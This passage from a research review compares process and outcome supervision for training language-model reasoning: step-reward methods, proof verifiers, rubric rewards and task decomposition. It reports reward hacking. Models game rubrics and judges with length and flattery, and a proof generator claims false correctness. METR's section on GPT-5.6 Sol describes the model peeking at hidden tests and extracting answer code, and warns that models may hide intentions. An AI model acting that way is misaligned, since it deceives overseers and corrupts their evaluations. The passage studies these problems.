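final marks when the remaining signal is weak, where Δ² is the initial difference between the two steps and ε is the permitted error. The requirement therefore grows exponentially with k. With a fixed number of marks, the learner can look back at most about ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps, which is the critical horizon. For a million marks and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of marks when η is 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

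Sampling many continuations from the same point, as GRPO does from the start of each problem, only partly helps because their results are correlated. If any two results have a correlation of 0.1, even a very large number of continuations gives no more information than ten independent ones.

The two papers are consistent. According to Emadi, the coverage number in this model grows exponentially with the number of steps, which puts the model outside the conditions where the theorem of Jia and colleagues is useful. Step supervision also means different things in the two papers. For Jia and colleagues, the reward for a step is its share of the total. If only the final answer earns a reward, every earlier share is zero and the step rewards add no information. Emadi's step labels add information from an expert or a formal checker about whether each step is valid.

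Emadi's bound also counts only the information in the final marks. A language model can process the steps as well, and it has learned some mathematics before reinforcement learning begins, so it can recognise that 12 × 25 is not 290 without thousands of marked solutions. DeepMind's ORM, for example, learned to judge steps fairly well from final-answer labels alone. And the bound requires blurring at every step, but a mistake that no later step can repair may show clearly in the result.

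Emadi tested the theory on simulated chains and on GSM8K, whose solutions are too short to be good evidence about chains as long as R1's. R1-Zero learned from chains thousands of tokens long, but this doesn't refute the bound, because nobody knows how many steps, in Emadi's sense, those chains contain. The theory allows for step rewards to help, but only experiments can show how much they do.

### PRIME: step rewards learned from final answers

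DeepSeek gave up on PRMs partly because developers have to keep retraining them as the model changes, and fresh step labels are expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided the labels with a method called PRIME. Its PRM is a language model that learns only whether complete answers were right, but its form allows a program to read off a reward for every token:

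r = β log(π / π_ref).

Here π is the probability the PRM gives to a token given the text before it, and π_ref is the probability a reference model gives to the same token. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so if the PRM gives a token 60 per cent and the reference model gives it 30 per cent, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, and training adjusts the PRM so that this score predicts the final mark.

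1. The model being trained writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program marks them.
2. The program drops problems that are much too easy or too hard for the model.
3. The PRM assigns a reward to each token, then trains on the new answers and their marks.
4. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the final marks and updates the model.

Cui and colleagues started from a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion weights, which averaged 28.8 per cent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after some supervised learning. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, it averaged 36.9 per cent with rewards for the final outcome alone and 41.0 per cent with PRIME, a gap of 4.1 points. The paper's abstract reports a much larger improvement of 15.1 points because it compares the model after 592 steps of PRIME with the model before any reinforcement learning.

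A fair comparison therefore shows a gain of about four points. The gain was five points on MATH, but there was none on the 2024 AIME, where both runs scored 20.0 per cent. On its training problems, PRIME matched the outcome-only run in 40 per cent as many steps. Cui and colleagues stopped the outcome-only run at 240 steps, so it is unknown whether it would have caught up. One would expect faster learning from step rewards that contain no information beyond the final marks.

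Updating the PRM during training was essential. When Cui and colleagues kept it fixed, it became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the model changed, much as Math-Shepherd's PRM had. When they updated it, its accuracy rose. A PRM that was first trained on 500,000 extra examples did worse than one that began as a copy of the model being trained, perhaps because the extra examples did not resemble that model's answers.

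*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes the kind of PRM used in PRIME, reports that adding Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels brought no further improvement. However, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to tasks with a right-or-wrong result. Its method instead trains step rewards on comparisons between two attempts at the same task.

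### VeriGate: step rewards only when every answer fails

PRIME discards problems on which every answer fails, whereas Agrawal and colleagues use step rewards for those problems. In their method, VeriGate, a program first checks the final answers. If some are right and some wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. A PRM scores the steps only if every answer is wrong, and the model then learns from the differences in their scores.

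A step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 get credits of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit across all the answers to that problem and divides by the standard deviation. The tokens in a step with above-average credit become more likely, even though the answer was wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, using PRMs from Qwen and Math-Shepherd. They reported that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20 per cent for the smaller model and 12 per cent for the larger. It is unclear from their summary whether these gains are over ordinary GRPO or over the models before training, so they can't be compared directly with PRIME's four points.

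They also argued that VeriGate is harder to exploit than a method that rewards the PRM's scores directly. If a model found a style that raised every credit by the same amount, subtracting the average would cancel the benefit. But the credits are sums, so a model could still gain by writing more steps. A style that earns an extra 0.1 per step raises the first credit of a ten-step answer by 1.0 and that of a five-step answer by 0.5. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related problem, that summing step rewards compounds the PRM's errors and lets the model exploit steps that score too high.

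The more basic difficulty is that VeriGate uses the PRM on the hardest problems, where PRMs tend to be least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores tracked correctness fairly well on MATH but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct answers received low scores. The method makes sense if a poor signal is better than none, and their results suggest that this can be true for small models.

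### A program that compares steps with a worked solution

A program can also judge steps directly if it has a worked solution to compare them with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using a very small Qwen model (0.5 billion weights) on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in the dataset's solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. They also tried mixtures of the two and kept the other training settings the same.

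| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not reported |

Step rewards alone led to accuracy almost ten points higher than final-answer rewards alone. One likely reason is that a small model often gets some calculations right before making a mistake, and step rewards give partial credit for them. Step rewards also cover much of what final-answer rewards measure, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer.

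In the paper's measurements, the model trained only on step rewards had the lowest share of valid reasoning, and its solutions differed most in length from the reference solutions. It often contradicted itself or repeated steps. Adding a small weight on the final answer avoided most of these problems with little loss of accuracy. The sample is only 45 questions, but the results contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards also improved the reasoning, and they are enough to make it doubtful.

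Matching steps to a worked solution also rewards one way of splitting the problem. In the school-bus problem, a reference solution might begin with 12 × 25 = 300 pupils. A model could instead calculate that 25 × 0.4 = 10 pupils in each class take the bus, then 12 × 10 = 120, then 120 ÷ 30 = 4. Its first step is valid but would not match the reference. Nobody marks the model's steps by hand, but the reward is still determined by how people split the problem, and someone must have written a solution to every problem.

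### Learning to find the first wrong step

The PRM in PRIME assigns rewards without explaining them, and PRMs of this type are poor at locating mistakes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained one on 197,000 solutions marked right or wrong. It scored only 41.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. They thought a model would do better if it could reason before giving its verdict.

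In the TIPS method, the model reads a problem and someone else's solution, writes a chain of thought, labels each step of the solution as valid or not, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is right. It gets a reward of one if the verdict is correct and zero otherwise, regardless of its step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response, including the chain of thought and the step labels. If checking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, the model learns to check them carefully.

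TIPS training on only 3,200 marked solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights from 63.8 to 77.7. The version of the same model that thinks at length before answering rose from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 78.3 of Qwen's much larger PRM and close to o1-mini's 87.9. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels had scored 56.5, but that comparison is weak evidence about the labels, because both of the newer Qwen models scored above 56.5 before any TIPS training.

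Fan and colleagues found that training improved the model's step judgements by 13.9 points when it wrote a chain of thought before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't.

They also derived a condition for when this should work. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true outcome, Z the chain of thought, and R what the model has extracted from the solution before it starts to reason. The information that the chain contains about the steps is at least

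I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons. H_b(P) is the uncertainty corresponding to the model's remaining error rate, P, and the last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits and the model's verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. In mathematics, valid steps nearly always lead to a right answer, so the last term might be 0.1, and the chain must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.5, the bound would be negative, so the chain might not contain any information about the steps.

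This fits the weaker results on agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many turns, for example to search. TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first wrong step by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, from starting scores of 41.5 to 43.7 per cent. An agent often fails because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no clearly wrong step.

Even in mathematics, a model can learn to judge outcomes without learning to judge steps. One older Qwen model quickly got better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version trained on R1's solutions improved steadily at both. Fan and colleagues concluded that TIPS depends on the model already having a habit of checking step by step, much as outcome training on Countdown depended on existing habits.

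Training made TIPS better at finding errors but not much better at choosing answers. When it selected from eight solutions per problem, the thinking version of the model got 73.3 per cent right after training, up from 72.8 per cent. Using its labels as rewards for a reasoning model would be a separate test. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge PRMs by how much they help the model they train.

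### Who judges the steps

These methods all use step-level feedback, but people contribute to it in very different ways. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) separates PRMs trained on labelled steps from those that infer step rewards from weaker evidence, such as final answers. Sorting the newer methods by who or what judges the steps makes it clearer what they imply about human supervision.

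| Method | What judges the steps | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | A PRM trained on final marks | Problems with known answers |
| TIPS | A reasoning model trained on final marks | Problems with known answers |
| VeriGate | A PRM trained on the results of continuations, in Qwen's case with a language model as a second judge | Problems with known answers |
| Reward granularity | A program that compares calculations | A worked solution to every problem |
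| Reasoning state propagation | A PRM trained on human step labels and final marks | Step labels, and problems with known answers |

Reasoning state propagation is the one method here that uses human marks on individual steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for models that correct themselves. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first error, so their labels don't show whether a solution later recovered. For each step, the new PRM estimates the probability that it breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If the reasoning so far has a 10 per cent chance of being valid, and the next step has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it and an 80 per cent chance of repairing it, the chance that the reasoning is valid rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 81.5 per cent.

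Human labels train these estimates at individual steps. Outcome labels train the estimate at the end, and this also adjusts the earlier ones. Gan and colleagues used a randomly chosen fifth of PRM800K, plus three solutions with outcome labels for each solution with step labels. They reported that their PRM improved on Qwen's by an average of 5.6 per cent when guiding a search and 2.1 per cent when used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The two PRMs differ in base model, training data and design, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the human labels.

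Step rewards can therefore still help on checkable tasks, at least with models of up to 7 billion weights, but most of the recent gains do not depend on people marking steps. PRIME, TIPS and VeriGate derive their step judgements from known answers, so they extend outcome training more than they return to the human supervision behind PRM800K. Like outcome training, they need a final answer that a program can check, because they have no other source of reliable marks.

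## Tasks whose final answers cannot be checked

Nearly all the results in favour of outcome training come from problems with a known answer, a set of tests or a multiple-choice key. R1 and o1 overtook hand-structured methods mostly on such benchmarks. Supporters of process supervision were often more concerned with tasks that cannot be checked this way, such as Ought's example of a policy whose results take thirty years to appear.

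Uesato and colleagues proposed using outcome feedback for tasks with a "reliable and complete" measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. An unreliable measure marks some bad answers as good, while an incomplete one covers only part of what matters. In question answering, for example, checking only whether the answer is correct is incomplete, because a correct answer is hard to rely on if the user cannot see its sources.

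Developers can try to fix an outcome measure each time they catch a system gaming it, but Uesato and colleagues pointed out that this works only for gaming people can detect. They also expected outcome training to work best in mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

R1's success is therefore consistent with the rule, because DeepSeek trained it to reason mainly on tasks for which the rule recommends outcome feedback. But since 2025, developers have also tried training or prompting a language model to measure success where no other measure exists, an option the rule did not include.

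### How DeepSeek trained a model to mark proofs

Mathematical proof is a good test case because a proof has no final answer to match. Suppose a student has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and offers only 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 as evidence. The conclusion is right, since the question supplied it, but two examples don't prove it. Someone has to read the argument to catch the error, and marking enough arguments for reinforcement learning takes a lot of expert time. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

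DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but in November 2025 it published a method for training models on them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs without a reference solution.

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs.
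2. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
3. The verifier learned by reinforcement to write a list of problems with each proof, followed by a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

With this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score gets full marks even if the errors it listed don't exist. So the experts also graded a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

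The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. This model, the generator, also had to mark its own proof, because otherwise it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. With the required format, its reward was

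R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave itself, and m is the grade for its self-criticism. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always gets a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it gets the highest. In practice, a false claim of correctness should reduce the reward by more than the table shows, because it also lowers m.

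As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. If enough analyses reported an error and the meta-verifier confirmed it, the proof got the low score. If no analysis found a real error, it got a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. If one analysis has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a subtle error, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses will spot it. But copies of one model tend to miss the same errors, so repetition does not help with an error that the verifier cannot recognise. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues reported that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

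For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then used the analyses to write up to 512 revised proofs per round, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and earned 73.8 per cent of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human contestant. The Putnam problems had been public for almost a year by then, so the IMO result is stronger evidence.

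DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that reinforcement learning can work without a final answer to check. DeepSeek had rejected learned reward models for R1's reasoning, but here it used one and accepted the extra work of retraining it as the generator improved. People supplied a marking scale, and experts judged whole proofs and criticisms of proofs, but nobody labelled individual steps, as people had done for PRM800K. The experiments compare the finished model with rival models but not with one trained on human step labels, so they can't show which kind of supervision works better for proofs.

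### OpenAI and Google at the 2025 Olympiad

Four months earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and worked within the contest's time limits. The year before, Google DeepMind had used formal languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts had to translate the problems into these languages by hand, and that the computation took two to three days.

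| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who marked the proofs | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | The IMO's own coordinators |
| Training | General-purpose reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving |
| Method at the contest | Hours of reasoning, without tools or internet | Exploring several solutions in parallel and combining them |
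| Disclosed human guidance | None | A collection of good solutions, and general hints on IMO problems in the instructions |

Neither company explained what judged the proofs during training. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that progress on such problems meant "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". His colleague Sheryl Hsu, interviewed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), credited part of the success to being able to grade "outputs that aren't single answers". Those remarks suggest a learned judge of some kind, but not who or what taught it. The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

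Google's solutions and hints were structure that people supplied. Luong and Lockhart gave no score without them, so their contribution is unknown.

People also disagree about how well success with proofs predicts success on other uncheckable tasks. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a forum thread that reproduces Wei's announcement, one commenter objected that proofs are not hard to verify. The commenter argued that a formal checker can in principle verify a proof, so training may only have taught the model to imitate a checker, which would not help it act in the real world. Another replied that proofs are still much harder to mark than numerical answers, because they run to several pages and take experts hours to mark.

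Proofs lack an easy automatic check, but experts who read one carefully usually agree about whether it is valid. Wei similarly told Scientific American that readers agree on proofs more easily than on poetry. A verifier can learn from that agreement. It would have much less to learn from on a question such as which transit system a city should build, where experts may disagree for years.

### Proofs in research mathematics

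Research problems often lack the known solutions that competition problems have. In February 2026 OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists in several fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that proofs for such problems are difficult to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but reviewers had rejected one that it had been confident in.

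The difficulty grew in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model that could produce arguments faster than mathematicians could check them. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the manuscripts' main results have Lean versions (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). OpenAI said that some of the unformalised results could contain errors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

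Mathematicians also want more from a paper than validity. After an earlier OpenAI release of nearly 250 pages, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. A verifier that checks only for logical errors would miss this, so even a perfectly reliable one would be, in Uesato and colleagues' terms, an incomplete measure.

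### Rewards from written criteria

A single score for correctness leaves out most of what makes a medical answer, a piece of writing or a research report good. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early paper on using these judgements for reinforcement learning.

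Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for using plain language. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. In general, the reward is Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The criteria for a research report could include whether each claim has a source and whether the report deals with contrary evidence. Those for an essay could cover the order of the argument or the tone.

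In medicine, researchers often use HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 cases with rubrics from experts. In a typical arrangement, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on 4,000 of the cases, kept the other 1,000 for testing, and used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as the judge.

Step-level rewards can also come from a model judge. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, adapted Math-Shepherd's method to qualities such as how engaging an explanation is. They adjusted a judge to match a small number of human ratings, had a model complete a partial explanation several times, and labelled the latest step as good if most completions passed the judge. For conversations with students, which could not be completed without real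 replies, the judge scored the conversation so far. For general questions, where an answer has no clear steps, they scored the unfinished answer with a reward model trained on finished ones.

A single process reward model trained on mathematics, human values and tutoring together improved every quality measured. Using step scores to guide a search helped most where a program could check the answers, while subjective qualities gained more from training. This supports Uesato and colleagues' view that step feedback can be useful for tasks without checkable answers. It also shows a practical difficulty with their rule, since some of these tasks have no obvious steps, and a judge's score for a step may be no more reliable than its score for the whole answer.

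### How models game rubrics and judges

A higher rubric score after training is weak evidence of better answers, because the model was trained to raise that score. Having an independent judge compare the new answers with the old ones is a more informative test.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after rubric training, using strong language models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the original when they compared the answers without the rubric, rating five aspects of quality from 1 to 7. Training had taught the model to meet the rubric's criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

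A stronger judge is less likely to credit an answer for meeting a criterion when it doesn't, but better judging alone does not solve this. In this experiment, it weakened the preference for the original model without removing it, and the remaining problem was in the rubric. The judges that worked without a rubric are also language models with their own preferences, so their verdict is good evidence that a problem exists but does not reliably show how large it is.

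Weaknesses in the judge add to those in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 during training, while true quality falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The contribution from bias has then risen from 0.05 to 0.30, but the training curve looks like steady progress because, in practice, nobody can observe true quality directly.

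Because the final answers cannot be checked, researchers use a stronger judge as a stand-in for ground truth. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both mark the model's answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge credits nine criteria and the stronger judge accepts only six of them, the other three are overclaims. The main warning sign is that the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's falls. A training judge that is always 0.1 too generous cannot cause this, because a constant error shifts every score equally. But if both judges overrate long answers, both scores can rise as answers get longer, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

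*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two remedies. The first, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. The second, also called RubricArmor, tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither can guarantee that a rubric covers everything that matters.

### Whether rubrics bring human structure back

Rubrics bring back some of the structure that outcome training removed. The person writing one must know the subject well enough to split the idea of a good answer into parts and decide how much each part counts. If a rubric for a transit plan covered usefulness, cost and risk, its criteria would closely match the questions the person asks in Christiano and colleagues' example.

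A rubric would divide the assessment of a finished plan into separate questions but leave the model free to produce the plan in any way, unlike least-to-most prompting, which divides the work itself. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to supervising the process, because judging a proof requires judging its reasoning.

Dividing an assessment into criteria has a similar weakness to dividing a task into sub-questions, where one missing sub-question can spoil the answer. If a rubric leaves out factual precision, an answer can meet every criterion and still mislead its reader. Reinforcement learning makes the omission worse, because it trains the model to neglect the missing quality whenever doing so raises its score.

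So far, the structure that has returned mostly defines what counts as success, and people may supply less of it as models learn to write and apply the criteria. Experts wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but RubricArmor works on rubrics that language models generate, and DeepSeek eventually replaced its experts' marks with automatic labels.

### Cheating on tasks with automatic tests

An outcome measure can also be imperfect on tasks that a program marks. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model had cheated.

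| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts.

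These results show why the word "reliable" matters in Uesato and colleagues' rule. A training reward that accepted every passing result would make both successful cheating and honest solutions more likely. To prevent that, someone has to notice the cheating, which means looking at how the model got its result. The results don't show that outcome training made the model cheat, because METR measured behaviour during testing and thought that the prompts and task wording could also affect how often it happened.

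Rewarding a model's answers does not by itself keep its chain of thought readable or make it a faithful account of how the model reached those answers. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, and it praised OpenAI for not training against it, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR also warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

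## What the results imply for training by decomposition

The success of o1 and R1 suggests a simple argument against training AI on answers that people reach by splitting a task.

1. Reasoning structure designed by people lost to training on outcomes.
2. Training by decomposition depends on structure designed by people.
3. Therefore, models trained by decomposition will be less capable than their rivals.

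If the conclusion is true, it matters even to people who care mainly about safety, because a safe method does little good unless developers adopt it.

The first premise runs together three claims:

- *Designed pipelines lose when people use the model.* Researchers have tested this directly, with mixed results. OpenAI's o3 did better without o1-ioi's pipeline than o1-ioi did with it, but NVIDIA's pipelines still added a lot to reasoning models.
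- *Step rewards lose in training.* Researchers have tested this too. DeepSeek gave up on step rewards without publishing scores, while other teams found that they helped small models.
- *Decomposed training targets lose.* Here the model learns to give an answer that someone built from parts. Nobody seems to have compared this with outcome training at anything like R1's scale.

The argument depends on the third claim, but nearly all of its evidence is about the first two. A defender of decomposition can also reply that the bitter lesson is about where capability comes from, not where oversight comes from.

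### Whether a learner can pass its supervisor

A better version of the argument starts from the limits of the people who supply the training signal, not from an analogy with prompts and pipelines. Someone who compares transit designs by usefulness, cost and risk will miss any advantage those criteria don't cover, and a model trained on that person's verdicts will learn to miss it too. An outcome-trained model can find a method by chance that nobody had thought of and learn it because it worked. People on AI-safety forums have similarly argued that process-based feedback in general is probably safe but can't compete, because it only teaches a model to imitate its teacher.

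The usual reply is that judging is easier than producing, so a model can learn to produce what its supervisor would rate most highly instead of what the supervisor would have written. Suppose a model has learned to imitate a supervisor whose plans are good 10 per cent of the time. The supervisor reviews the model's plans and accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If developers train the model to reproduce the mix of accepted plans, 33 per cent of its plans will be good after one round, 69 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

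The model becomes a much better planner than its supervisor, who only has to judge the plans. But the calculation assumes that all bad plans are equally easy to spot. If some of them fool the supervisor every time, training will make them more common faster than it does good plans.

This reply supports the version of iterated amplification that turns the person's combined judgement into a reward, but not the version Christiano and colleagues tested, which copies the person's answers. In the copying version, the model can still outperform an unaided person, because the person answers with help from copies of the model and that help improves. The model's limit is what a person could achieve with a very large team of assistants. Experiments would have to show whether that limit is lower than what outcome training can reach.

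### Training on splits that people designed

Christiano and colleagues compared training on decomposed targets with training on known answers, using five small algorithmic tasks. In one task, the model gets a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied, say, 13 times. A program splits this into six applications, six more on the result, and one final application. The model answers the two six-step questions, and the program looks up the last step. Other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and finding a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

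The model trained by decomposition learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the decomposition method called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model learned to imitate the program. The decomposition method used about twice as much computation per question.

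In this direct comparison, training on decomposed targets nearly matched supervised learning from correct answers, but the comparison did not include reinforcement learning. The questions were also always split validly, and the simplest ones always got true answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

Errors also accumulated slightly from level to level, because a combined answer is right only if several sub-answers are. If two sub-answers are each right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, both are right 98 per cent of the time. If every level doubles the number of answers that must be right and nothing corrects the mistakes, accuracy falls to about 72 per cent after five levels.

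In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition with real people on summarising whole novels, a task that takes a person many hours. (This is Jeff Wu of OpenAI, who did not work on the ProRL comparison.) They trained GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion weights to write the summaries, although the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

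1. A program cut the book into sections. People wrote summaries of some sections, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People compared pairs of the model's summaries. A reward model learned their preferences, and the summarising model trained against it by reinforcement learning.
3. The program joined the summaries of neighbouring sections, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarised the joined text. People supplied examples and comparisons for this task as well.
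4. The program repeated the joining until one summary covered the whole book.

Labellers who judged a higher-level summary read only the summaries below it. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if labellers had needed to read the whole book. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed from one level to another.

To test the models, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model summaries read like lists of events.

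Much of the trouble came from splitting books into sections and summarizing each one separately. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw the passage without its context, reported a marriage proposal. A feeling that builds through small hints can also be lost, because no single hint is important enough to include in a section's summary. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, and training on the full tree of tasks worked no better than training on its first branch. Wu and colleagues warned that "task decomposition could be fundamentally limiting".

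"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" could not compare its method with a model that summarized books without dividing them, because GPT-3 could not read a whole book at once. Its large model beat earlier systems on BookSum, a collection of book summaries, by three to four points on a measure of overlap with human summaries. Its 6-billion-weight model only roughly matched those systems, so size probably accounts for much of the lead. The paper also left out the last step of amplification, which is training one model to go straight from book to summary. Its system still ran the whole tree of summarizing steps each time someone used it, so the project is partly a test of a designed pipeline.

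Ought's later paper, *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), is weaker evidence about training, despite its title. It describes how developers can improve a pipeline by looking at each step, finding the one that fails, and splitting or rewriting it. The researchers had the correct answers throughout and trained only small classifiers.

| Task | Starting pipeline | Improved pipeline |
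|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
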